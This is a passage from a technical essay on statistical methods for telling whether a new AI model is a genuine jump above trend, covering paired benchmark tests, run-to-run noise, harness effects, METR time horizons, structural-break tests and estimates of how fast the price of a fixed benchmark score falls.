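An old model scores 70% on a 200-question benchmark and a new one scores 76%. They get the same result on 172 questions, so those questions don't show which is better. Of the other 28, the new model alone answers 20 correctly and the old model alone answers 8. If the models were equally good, each of these 28 questions would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 3.6%. The gain therefore passes the conventional 5% threshold. An analyst who treated the two scores as independent would get a chance of about 18%, which misses the threshold. Without comparing the models question by question, equal precision would require a separate set of about 560 questions for each model.

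Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used the test to check whether compressing a model damages it. In their typical case, accuracy is 50% and the original and compressed models disagree on 10% of questions. Ignoring the pairing then overstates the standard error about 2.2-fold, which loses as much precision as discarding four-fifths of the questions. With the pairing, they could detect that one compressed model was worse, although its accuracy had dropped by only 0.79%.

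A compressed model is nearly a copy of the original, however, and pairing helps less when two systems fail on different questions. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which two methods disagree on 9 of 20 problems, with 8 favoring one method and 1 favoring the other. The split is statistically significant (p = 0.039), but with so much disagreement, pairing reduces the standard error by only about 4%. A model that really has jumped probably resembles its predecessor less than a compressed model resembles its original.

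The test also needs results for each question, which developers often do not publish. It can only show that a new model is better than an old one, which the trend already predicts.

### Repeated runs

The same model can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Developers usually have models choose words partly at random, but turning this off does not make results fully repeatable, because computers round numbers as they calculate. The rounding depends on the hardware, the software and even which other requests are being processed at the same time. Kübler and colleagues cite work in which changes that should have made no difference shifted accuracy by up to 9% in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

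Averaging over several runs reduces this error but not the error from which questions the benchmark happens to include. METR typically has each model attempt each task eight times. If the attempts were independent, as the usual fit assumes, about 60% of these sets of eight should be unanimous (all successes or all failures). Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were, so later attempts mostly repeat the first result. Eight runs on 200 questions produce 1,600 results, and the standard error for a score of 70% would fall to 1.1 points if they were all independent. If every set were unanimous, it would stay at 3.2 points, the same as for a single run.

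### Test setups

A model takes a test through a harness, the software that presents each task, carries out the model's actions and controls what it can remember. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of interactive puzzles mentioned earlier, can depend heavily on the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, but only with an adapter for its provider. It scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

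The original GPT-6 Astra had shown a similar gap in September. It scored 62.7% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% on the adapted one:

| | Standard harness | Adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The newer model scored 7.6 points higher than the older one on the standard harness and 0.1 points higher on the adapted one, while switching from the standard to the adapted harness raised scores by about 30 to 37 points. Comparing September's standard score with November's adapted score would therefore show a 37-point rise in two months, most of it due to the harness.

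A low effort setting does not explain the September gap. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the standard run used the maximum effort setting. The standard harness also lets a model carry forward notes it selects, so the model did not start from nothing at each step.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect result to the harness. The distinction may not matter to customers who can use the same harness, since a better harness improves what they can buy. But it matters a great deal for a trend, because a change of harness partway through the data looks just like a jump in model performance. Adding more questions does not reduce this error. Comparing models on the same harness avoids it, as does treating each combination of model and harness as a separate product.

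### Leaked questions

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. One check is to rescore the model without the public questions. METR (2026) did this for its time horizons, leaving out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%.

Contamination probably doesn't explain this fall, although it looks like the obvious cause. Nearly all of the fall came from a handful of public AI research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. On one, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and the model is generally good at this type of task. METR thinks the result shows how much a few tasks can matter. An analyst who removes public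 tasks to guard against contamination may therefore also discard evidence of a real strength.

### Ceilings

Strong models correctly answer nearly all the questions on some benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that math benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench.

Suppose a model scores 98% on a 200-question benchmark, missing four questions. A successor with a perfect score would differ from it on only those four. If the two models were equally good, four differences would all favour the same model one time in eight, so McNemar's test cannot show a significant improvement at the 5% level, however much better the successor is. The p-value falls below 5% only with at least six differences, all in the new model's favour.

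A perfect score puts only a loose upper limit on a model's true failure rate. A model that answers 200 out of 200 questions correctly could still have a failure rate of up to about 1.5%, so one failure in 70 and one in a million are both possible. These rates are far apart on the logit scale, and the only real way to distinguish them is to use harder questions.

### How certain time horizons are

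METR's suite of about 230 tasks has none over 30 hours, and Kwa and colleagues point out that measuring a horizon accurately takes many tasks of about the same length as the horizon. METR estimates that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. The uncertainty was larger for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR put at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval, quoted in *how to game the metr plot*, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If horizons double every four months, roughly the recent pace, that interval covers 14 months of progress. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, also has a very wide interval.

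Even with the model's attempts held fixed, the horizon depends on the analysis. METR tried many variations on Claude Opus 4.6, including these:

| Analysis | Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

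In the second row, the model's horizon falls even though it is credited with more successes. This happens because METR fits one smooth curve to each model's results. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which moves the point where it crosses 50% to a longer task length. Counting those failures as successes therefore makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon.

The noise in the last two rows comes from the people who did the tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts take between a third and three times as long as the task's true length. The tasks that appear longest therefore probably include many whose times are too high, and these tasks determine the strongest models' horizons. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. It warns that the result is very uncertain,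 but the correction made little difference to 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5. An error that inflates only the newest models' horizons can be mistaken for a jump.

METR treats the time humans need for each task as known exactly, even when it comes from only a few successful attempts or, where nobody succeeded, from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis from November 2026, carried this uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time. The horizons' intervals became 14% wider. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

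An error shared by all the human times cancels out of the doubling time. If every human time is half what it should be, so is every horizon, and on a log scale all the points move down by the same distance. The slope and each model's distance from the line stay the same. Errors that vary with task length do not cancel out. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible source of such errors, that more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. This would make long tasks look shorter than they are and lower the horizons of the best models in particular.

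A robust doubling time also depends on assuming that the trend is a straight line. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trends that matched past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The same new model could be ahead of one of these trends and behind another.

### When the scale is uneven

The other re-analysis, by Nguyen and Fithian, is about the scale itself. Their flexible curve f, which all 26 models share, takes the place of the straight line in METR's formula:

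logit(chance of success) = α − β × f(log t)

Here α is the model's ability, t is the human time, and f can be any function that never decreases. They fitted the curve on about four-fifths of the 79 families of similar tasks and predicted the results on the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every family. The curve was better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these models' revised horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

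The nearly flat stretch of f between 2 and 30 minutes affects those models most. A straight line can fit well overall and still miss that stretch. *BRIDGE* (2026), which predicts human task times from AI results, fitted a straight line to METR's tasks with an R² of 0.81, so the line accounted for 81% of the variation.

An uneven difficulty scale can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3-minute tasks have a difficulty of 0, 30-minute tasks 0.3 and 5-hour tasks 2, and that the best model's ability rises by 0.3 every quarter. The horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 in one quarter, then takes almost six more to reach 5 hours. A plot of horizons would show a leap followed by a slowdown, even though ability rose steadily. Where difficulty rises steeply with task length, a real leap in ability may add little to the horizon.

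METR's published plot largely avoids this problem by accident. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates α to match METR's horizons, the two were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. The straight-line fit uses results on tasks of every length, so a local flat stretch has little influence on it. The plot seems to track ability well, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. It is sensible to check whether any apparent jump appears in both ability and horizon.

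Nobody knows the shape of f beyond the present tasks, and it could be flat or steep there too. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the new tasks are unusually easy or hard for models given how long they take people, the trend could bend where the old tasks end and the new ones begin.

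### Capability indices at the top of the range

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) averages out some of these errors by combining many benchmarks, but it has the same trouble with the newest models. Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals, here for models that led the index when they came out:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 2.8 |
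| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 5.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 6.4 |

The leading models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so the interval for Claude Fable 5 is as wide as five and a half months of progress. If a new model were two months ahead of the trend, no one could tell from its score.

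Benchmark ceilings probably explain part of the widening. On a 200-question benchmark with a slope of 0.21, like ARC-AGI's, sampling error alone makes a model's ECI uncertain by 0.7 points when the model scores 70% and by 2.4 points when it scores 98%. Stronger models score in the informative middle range on fewer benchmarks.

Another part may come from the scale's two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which have no intervals. If the estimated distance between those two models is wrong, every score above 150 is too high or too low, by an amount that grows with its distance from 150. Two new models would share this error, much as two models both benefit from an easy set of questions. Overlapping intervals therefore do not prove that two models are indistinguishable. Epoch AI refits the index on 500 resampled versions of the data, so the better comparison is to calculate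 the gap between the two models in each version and see how much it varies.

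## Testing whether a departure from trend exceeds chance

The new $2 model in the made-up market costs one-fifth as much as the $10 model, the only earlier one that scores at least 74%. Whether this is a jump depends on how fast prices usually fall and how long ago the $10 model came out. Suppose that the price of a given score falls 7 times a year and that the $10 model is ten months old. The trend then predicts a saving of

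7^(10/12) = 5.06 times

or a price of $1.98. The new model is almost exactly on trend.

If the price were further from the predicted $1.98, the analyst would have to check how often earlier models missed the trend by as much. Suppose the standard deviation of past models around the trend is a factor of 2, so about two-thirds of them cost between half and double the predicted price. Two standard deviations are then a factor of 4, so a model that far ahead of the trend would cost $0.49, about 20 times less than the $10 model (4 × 5.06 ≈ 20).

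### A prediction interval for one new model

The figure of $0.49 takes the trend as known exactly. In practice the analyst estimates it from a few earlier models, usually with a regression on log price:

ln(price) = a − g × t

Here t is the date in years and g the yearly rate of decline (ln 7 = 1.95 in the example). The error in predicting a new model's log price at date t₀ has a standard deviation of

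√( s² × [1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / Σ(t_i − t̄)²] + m² )

where s is the scatter of the n earlier models around the line and t̄ is their average date. The 1 in the brackets stands for the new model's own scatter, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further the analyst extrapolates. The term m is extra measurement error in the new model's result. It should cover only the extra, because s already includes the ordinary errors in earlier scores.

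A 95% prediction interval extends about two of these standard deviations each way, or 2.31 if the line comes from only ten models. Suppose that the ten earlier prices are three months apart and that the last is the $10 model's, which lies on the line. Suppose also that the new model answered only 200 questions, giving its score a standard error of 3.1 points, while the earlier scores came from much larger tests. Between the $3 model and the $10 model, each extra point of score raises the price by about 16%, so an error of 3.1 points is worth a factor of 1.6 in price. The threshold for a jump then moves a long way:

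| Errors included | Price below which the new model is a jump | Saving on the $10 model |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter only | $0.49 | 20 times |
| Scatter and uncertainty in the fit | $0.23 | 44 times |
| Scatter, fit and extra measurement error | $0.18 | 57 times |

Most of the increase comes from extrapolation, since the new model arrives almost two years after the middle of the data.

The analyst has to fit the trend line without the new model, for the same reason that super-efficiency leaves a producer out of its own reference set. In this example, including the new model would pull the line 46% of the way towards it on the log scale, so a price at one-ninth of the trend would appear to be at about one-third.

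A 74% score has no price history from which to estimate a trend, so the analyst has to use the rate from lower scores and assume that prices fall equally fast at 74%. The analyst must also measure the trend and the new model's saving on the same kind of frontier. On the DEA frontier in raw prices, the new model was only 3.25 times cheaper, and comparing that with a 5-fold trend measured with FDH would wrongly suggest that the model fell short of the trend.

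### Record-setting models

Analysts often fit trends only to models that set a record when they came out. This is reasonable for a study of the frontier, but record scores tend to overstate a model's ability. When several models are about equally good, the one in first place is likely to have been lucky with the questions.

The bias grows with the number of competing models. Suppose that every model has a true score of 70% on a 500-question benchmark and that the random errors in their measured scores are independent. The best of 10 models will score about 73.2% on average, and the best of 50 about 74.6%. Testing more models therefore tends to produce higher records even if no model improves. The real effect is usually smaller, because models that answer the same questions share much of their random error.

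Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this "winner's curse" on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks with results for 173 models. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, ranked the models again, and recorded how far the winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on all 500. After scaling the excess to the size of the full benchmark, they estimated that the top score was inflated by 0.9 points. The two tied leaders had scored 79.2%, so their corrected score is 78.3%. Each leader came first in only about 30% of the draws, and the third-ranked model came first in 26%.

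The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. These seven advances may be real, since luck had inflated the old records too. But a half-point rise is very weak evidence that the new leader is better than the old one, let alone ahead of the trend.

Much of the inflation cancels when an analyst compares a new record with a trend fitted to old records, but not when the trend is fitted to all models or the number of competitors has grown. Record-setters also scatter less than other models, because none of them can score below the previous record. A prediction interval based on them is therefore too narrow for judging an ordinary release.

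### Many benchmarks and many releases

A test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing unusual has happened. If an analyst tests an ordinary model on 20 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one apparent jump is 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%. Results on real benchmarks are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but reporting only the most impressive benchmark still raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%. Trying several target scores, frontiers or starting dates also raises it.

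Leaderboards have this problem because they encourage readers to compare every pair of models, and K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) proposes analysing all the scores in one statistical model instead of testing the pairs separately. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) re-examined a ranking of nine models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. After a correction for the 36 possible pairs, 3 of the 8 gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

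False alarms also accumulate when an analyst tests every new release. A 5% test applied to each of 40 ordinary models will produce two false alarms on average, with an 87% chance of at least one.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level among the tests. With 40 tests, each has to pass at 0.125%. If the analyst looks only for models ahead of the trend and takes the trend as known, the threshold rises from 1.6 to 3.0 standard deviations. In the five-model example, the saving needed rises from 16-fold to 41-fold.

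This protection also makes the analyst miss more real jumps. If a new technique made a model 4 times cheaper than the trend predicts, the uncorrected test would detect the jump 64% of the time and the corrected test only 15%. Rules designed for continuous monitoring can ease this trade-off by adding up evidence from successive releases.

Successive tests against the same trend are not independent. If the fitted line falls too slowly, every later model will tend to appear ahead of it, so a single error in the slope can produce several false detections.

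### Level shifts and slope changes

Once several models have followed a suspected jump, the analyst can ask whether the trend itself has changed. The regression then needs two more terms:

ln(price) = a − g × t − c × D − d × D × (t − t*)

D is 0 before the break date t* and 1 afterwards. The coefficient c is a one-time fall in price, and d is an increase in the yearly rate at which the price falls. A pure level shift has a positive c and a d of zero, and a lasting speed-up has a positive d.

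Estimating d takes time. Suppose that the yearly rate doubles, from 1.95 to 3.9 on the log scale, while new price records are still set every three months with a scatter of a factor of 2. Even if the old rate is known exactly, the increase is only 1.6 times its standard error after four records. It exceeds 2 standard errors only with the fifth record, a year after the first.

The usual test for such breaks is the one that the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines before and after the break, and compares the sums of squared errors:

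F = [ (S₁ − S₂) / 2 ] / [ S₂ / (n − 4) ]

S₁ is the squared error of the single line, and S₂ is the combined squared error of the two lines. The 2 is the number of restrictions, since the single line requires both the height and the slope to stay the same. The 4 is the number of coefficients in the two lines.

If 20 observations give S₁ = 10 and S₂ = 6, then F is 5.33. An F at least this large would occur 1.7% of the time without a real break. A large F shows that the height, the slope or both have changed. The analyst has to look at c and d separately to find out which changed and in which direction.

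### Why a searched break date needs a stricter test

The 1.7% in that example is correct only if the analyst chose the break date before looking at the data, for instance because a new chip went on sale that day. The usual F distribution applies to known dates, as *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) explains. When the date is unknown, analysts commonly calculate F at every possible date and keep the largest value, called sup-F. Like testing many benchmarks, trying many dates makes a large value more likely to occur by chance.

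Tests at neighbouring dates use nearly the same data, so a Bonferroni correction would be too strict. The usual theory also fails, because the break date is a parameter that exists only if there is a break. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out the distribution of the largest test statistic when there is no break.

The critical values also depend on how much of the series the analyst searches. Dates too near the ends leave too few observations on one side to fit a line, so analysts trim them. According to the manual for Stata's *estat sbsingle*, a command that runs these tests, Andrews recommends trimming 15% at each end when there is no reason to choose another figure. For two restrictions and 15% trimming, the corrected table that Andrews (2003) published under the same title gives critical values of 10.00, 11.72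 and 15.56. These are for the Wald statistic, which is F times the number of restrictions, so they have to be halved:

| Significance level | F needed, date known in advance (large sample) | F needed, date found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 5.00 |
| 5% | 3.00 | 5.86 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 7.78 |

An analyst who searched for the break date but used the ordinary 5% critical value of 3.00 would find a break in about 40% of series that had none. With a critical value that accounts for the search, the example's F of 5.33 would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

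Instead of using sup-F, one can average the statistic over all the dates, which Stata's manual describes as much more likely to detect a real break. In the manual's example, on 222 quarters of US interest rates, the largest statistic gives a p-value of 0.044 and the average gives 0.147. An analyst who tries both and reports the more favorable result is again testing more than once.

### The May 2024 break in token prices

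Du searched for a break in 60 posted token prices from 2020 to 2026. The largest F-statistic was 5.74, for a break on 1 May 2024, with 16 prices before that date and 44 after. Du reports a p-value of 0.005, calls the break significant at the 1% level, and interprets it as the point when competition began to drive prices down faster.

The reported p-value of 0.005 appears to be wrong for a date found by search. It matches the ordinary F distribution for an F of 5.74 with 60 observations and two restrictions, which would be right if Du had picked May 2024 in advance. For a searched date, 5.74 lies between the 10% critical value of 5.00 and the 5% critical value of 5.86, and the p-value is about 0.056.

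This makes the break borderline, and its significance at the 5% level depends on the trimming. The break is significant if the search leaves out 20% of the observations at each end, which gives a critical value of 5.63, but not if it leaves out 10%, which gives 6.09. It is not significant at the 1% level under any of these choices.

The date is also uncertain. Du found a second peak at 1 July 2024, with an F of 5.29, and linked it to the launch of GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model. The May peak coincides with the launches of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model priced at $0.14 per million input tokens. Tests two months apart share almost all their data, so the two peaks are weak evidence that there were two separate events, or that one explanation is better than the other.

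The mix of prices in the series is a bigger problem. Du pooled models from three price tiers, and release date explains only 24% of the variation in their log prices. Prices in the most expensive tier begin in March 2024, two months before the supposed break, so a change in the mix of models could produce a large F statistic even if no model's price changed. The series also does not hold the score fixed, so even a clear break would not show that the efficiency frontier had started to move faster.

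### Small samples and uneven noise

Andrews' critical values are meant for long series with fairly even noise. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that these values perform poorly when the noise varies in size over time or when the explanatory variables change only slowly. AI data often have uneven noise. The ECI, for example, has wider intervals for the newest models.

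The remedy is to simulate the critical values from the data, a method known as the bootstrap. The analyst fits a single line, adds randomly reshuffled errors to create thousands of artificial series with no break, and repeats the whole search on each. The p-value is the share of these series with a sup-F at least as large as the real one. O'Reilly and Whelan used a "wild" bootstrap, which keeps each error at its own date but randomly changes it, for instance by flipping its sign, so noisy periods stay noisy. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) recommends always using a bootstrap, even when standard critical values are available.

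A recent study of AI research skill shows how much this can matter. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models design and interpret experiments on eight AI research tasks. They measured how much less computing time a model needed than the best human expert to reach the same score, and separately how good its final result was. They then searched for a break in each measure across 17 frontier models and ran the search again on 3,000 artificial series:

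| Series | Largest F | p-value, date known in advance | p-value, Andrews' distribution | p-value, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token prices (Du) | 5.74 | 0.005 | about 0.06 | not reported |
| Final result (Jaffe and Sherburn) | 7.2 | about 0.008 | about 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Computing time (Jaffe and Sherburn) | 26.5 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The final result, an F of 7.2, would be significant at the 5% level on Andrews' table, but the bootstrap shows that values this large occur fairly often by chance. With 17 models, the search can leave as few as three on one side of the break, and a line through three points often fits very well by luck. Du's series is longer, but a bootstrap could change its p-value too.

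The break in computing time is much stronger. Jaffe and Sherburn place it at the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They estimate that the models' advantage doubled every 14 months before that date and every 3 months after it. When they resampled the tasks and runs, the best break date was GPT-5.2's release in only 48% of the draws, and the later release of GPT-5.4 was the next most common choice. The evidence that the rate changed is therefore better than the evidence for when it changed. Letting the date vary widened the 95% interval for the new doubling time from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0 months.

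### Gradual acceleration

Even a highly significant break does not prove that anything happened on the break date. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) showed that a break test will detect a break in a smoothly accelerating trend if the series is long enough.

Two lines can fit data much better than one even when the trend has no sudden break. For example, if a quantity grows with the square of time and there is no noise, its rate rises steadily, yet two lines that meet at the middle of the period remove 94% of the squared error left by a single line. Jaffe and Sherburn found that their models were above a single line at both ends of the period and below it in the middle. A sudden break would produce this pattern, but so would a smooth curve.

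Vera-Valdés therefore tested for curvature by adding a term such as t² or t × log(t) to the straight line and checking whether the term's coefficient was positive. This can detect a rising rate without assuming that the rate changed on one day. To find when the acceleration first became detectable, Vera-Valdés repeated the test with each added month of data, 432 times in all. Taking the first month with a p-value below 5% would have dated the onset too early, so the study used a bootstrap for the largest result across all 432 tests. An analyst who checks an AI trend after every release needs a similar correction.

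### How soon a doubled rate would show

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly their capability index would detect a faster trend. In a typical simulation, they created 600 models released between 2020 and 2030, with capabilities that rose along a straight line until the start of 2027 and twice as fast afterwards. They added random noise, gave each model scores on a quarter of 30 simulated benchmarks, and discarded scores near 0% or 100%. The benchmarks became harder at a steady rate throughout.

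They then estimated the capabilities from the scores alone, as they would with real data. They fitted a line with one bend, using mainly the frontier models, and estimated the bend's date from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio (the rate after the bend divided by the rate before it) exceeded a chosen threshold.

With moderate noise and all models speeding up, they detected a doubled rate within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold speed-up took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold one.

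This is much quicker than the year needed in the example of quarterly price records, but the imaginary data were much better. They included about 60 models a year rather than four records, and in the typical set-up the noise was equivalent to only about one month of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured for real models. By comparison, a scatter of a factor of 2 in prices that fall by a factor of 7 a year is equivalent to more than four months of progress.

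The method was fast but also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated trends with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. A slope fitted to two or three months of data is very uncertain, so it can easily be twice the old slope by chance. A threshold on the slope ratio does not account for this uncertainty, unlike a sup-F test with proper critical values.

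With a false-alarm rate of 38%, a detection is weak evidence. If an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled in speed, a detection would raise that chance to only about 23%, even if the method never missed a real doubling. Ho and colleagues describe the method as fairly ad hoc and suggest using it to decide what to investigate further. A stricter threshold would make the test more reliable by reducing false alarms, but it would also lengthen the detection delay beyond two to three months.

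The simulations also assume that progress speeds up once, on a single date. Epoch AI points out that a real acceleration might be more continuous, for example if AI systems gradually took over more AI research. The rate would then rise only a little in the first few months, so the change would probably take longer to detect than a sudden doubling. The simulated trends contain no level shifts either. A one-time step soon after the bend can look like a steeper slope until enough later models arrive, and the simulations don't measure how often the method would mistake one for the other.

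## How fast the price of a fixed score has fallen

Testing for a jump requires a trend to compare the new model with. In the examples so far, the price of a given score was assumed to fall by a factor of 7 each year. Published estimates of that factor range from about 5 to 900. Much of the spread arises because analysts choose different scores and define the price differently.

Most of the estimates use the same method. The analyst picks a score, goes through the models in order of release, and keeps each one that scores at least that high at a lower price than every earlier model that did. Regressing the log of these record low prices on date, as before, gives g, the yearly rate at which the price of that score declines. The price falls by a factor of e^g a year and halves every 12 × ln 2 / g months. For example, if the price falls by a factor of 40 a year, g is 3.69 and the price halves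 every 2.3 months.

The venture capital firm a16z published an early estimate of this decline in 2024 under the name "LLMflation". In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only public model that scored 42 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, the cheapest model with that score cost $0.06, a thousandfold fall, or about tenfold a year. The price of a score of 83 had fallen 62-fold since March 2023, which is also close to tenfold a year. Tenfold a year became a common rule of thumb for how fast the price of a fixed score falls.

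### Epoch AI's study of six benchmarks

In 2025, Epoch AI applied the design to six benchmarks and found much more variation. The benchmarks were MMLU, GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), MATH-500 and MATH level 5 (mathematics problems), HumanEval (coding) and Chatbot Arena (people's ratings of paired chatbot answers). Whenever a model beat all earlier models on a benchmark, its score became a threshold. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each threshold that had at least four record-low prices, using an average price that gave input three times the weight of output.

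This gave 21 trends, with prices falling between 9 and 900 times a year and a median of 50. The best-known result is that the price of GPT-4's performance on GPQA Diamond fell 40 times a year. Regressions on the prices that Epoch AI lists give these rates for some of the thresholds:

| Score to match | Benchmark | Record prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo's | MMLU | 6 | Mar 2023 – Oct 2024 | 9 times |
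| GPT-4's | MMLU | 5 | Mar 2023 – Feb 2025 | 16 times |
| GPT-4's | GPQA Diamond | 6 | Mar 2023 – Dec 2024 | 40 times |
| GPT-4's | Chatbot Arena | 6 | Mar 2023 – Oct 2024 | about 75 times |
| GPT-4o's | MATH-500 | 4 | May – Dec 2024 | about 700 times |
| GPT-4o's | GPQA Diamond | 4 | May – Dec 2024 | 900 times |

The steepest slopes are based on very little data. The top three, for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond and on the two mathematics benchmarks, each have four record prices, the minimum that Epoch AI allowed. All three cover the same seven months, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to Microsoft's Phi 4 in December.

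On GPQA Diamond, the four prices are $7.50, $6.00, $2.19 and $0.12 per million tokens. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for their slope runs from no decline to a more than million-fold fall per year. The last price is for Phi 4, which scored 53%, exactly the threshold. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA Diamond scores at around 3 points. If Phi 4 had scored 52%, the next record lows would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, and the estimated rate of decline would have been about 150-fold per year instead of 900-fold.

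The 21 trends are not independent. They contain 119 data points but only 36 different prices, because a cheap, capable model sets a record at many thresholds at once. Phi 4, for example, is the last point in nine of the trends.

Epoch AI found that the fastest price declines all began after January 2024. When it dropped the earlier data, the median decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, which it took as a sign of a recent acceleration. The rise also appeared at performance levels that models had reached before 2024, so newer thresholds alone don't explain it. But a handful of cheap models from 2024 account for much of the rise, and Epoch AI said it was less clear whether the fastest declines would last.

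The 40-fold figure has better support, with six records over 21 months, but GPT-4's score on this benchmark is easy to match. It was 33%, and guessing gets 25% because each question has four options. Epoch AI had no direct result for the original GPT-4 and assumed it would score the same as a version from three months later.

### Steps at the start of a series

A regression can make a single price drop look like a steep trend. On MATH-500, the price of matching GPT-4o's score fell from $7.50 to $0.26 after 66 days, with the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Over the next five months, it fell only to $0.12. The regression fits a steady decline of about 700-fold per year, although the prices look more like a level shift followed by a slow decline.

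The design tends to produce such steps because each series starts with a model that has just set a record, and such models are often large and expensive. The first big fall in price may simply come from the developer's next small model.

An extreme case is ARC-AGI-1, an earlier and simpler set of puzzles than ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that a score of 88% cost roughly $4,500 per task in late 2024, when OpenAI's o3-preview was run with an enormous amount of computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* put the cost of the model's low-compute mode at $27 per task, for a somewhat lower score. A price series for 88% therefore starts at about 167 times the price of a series for the lower score, and almost any later model will make its decline look dramatic.

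### How the regression method changes the halving time

Håvard Tveit Ihle's benchmark WeirdML has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in the version used here, and in each one a model writes code and revises it after feedback. In the benchmark's records, GPT-4, from June 2023, cost about $0.60 per task. By mid-2025, Llama-3.3-70B matched its score for about $0.0014 per task, some 430 times less.

The analysis of these costs took the cheapest model at each score from 5% to 55%, in steps of five points, and noted its cost every month. It divided each series by its first value and fitted one line to all of them together. The same method, applied to Aider Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 programming exercises in six languages, gave a second set of results. The halving time depended heavily on the type of regression:

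| Regression | WeirdML: halving time | Fall per year | Aider Polyglot: halving time | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.37 months | 33 times | 2.43 months | 31 times |
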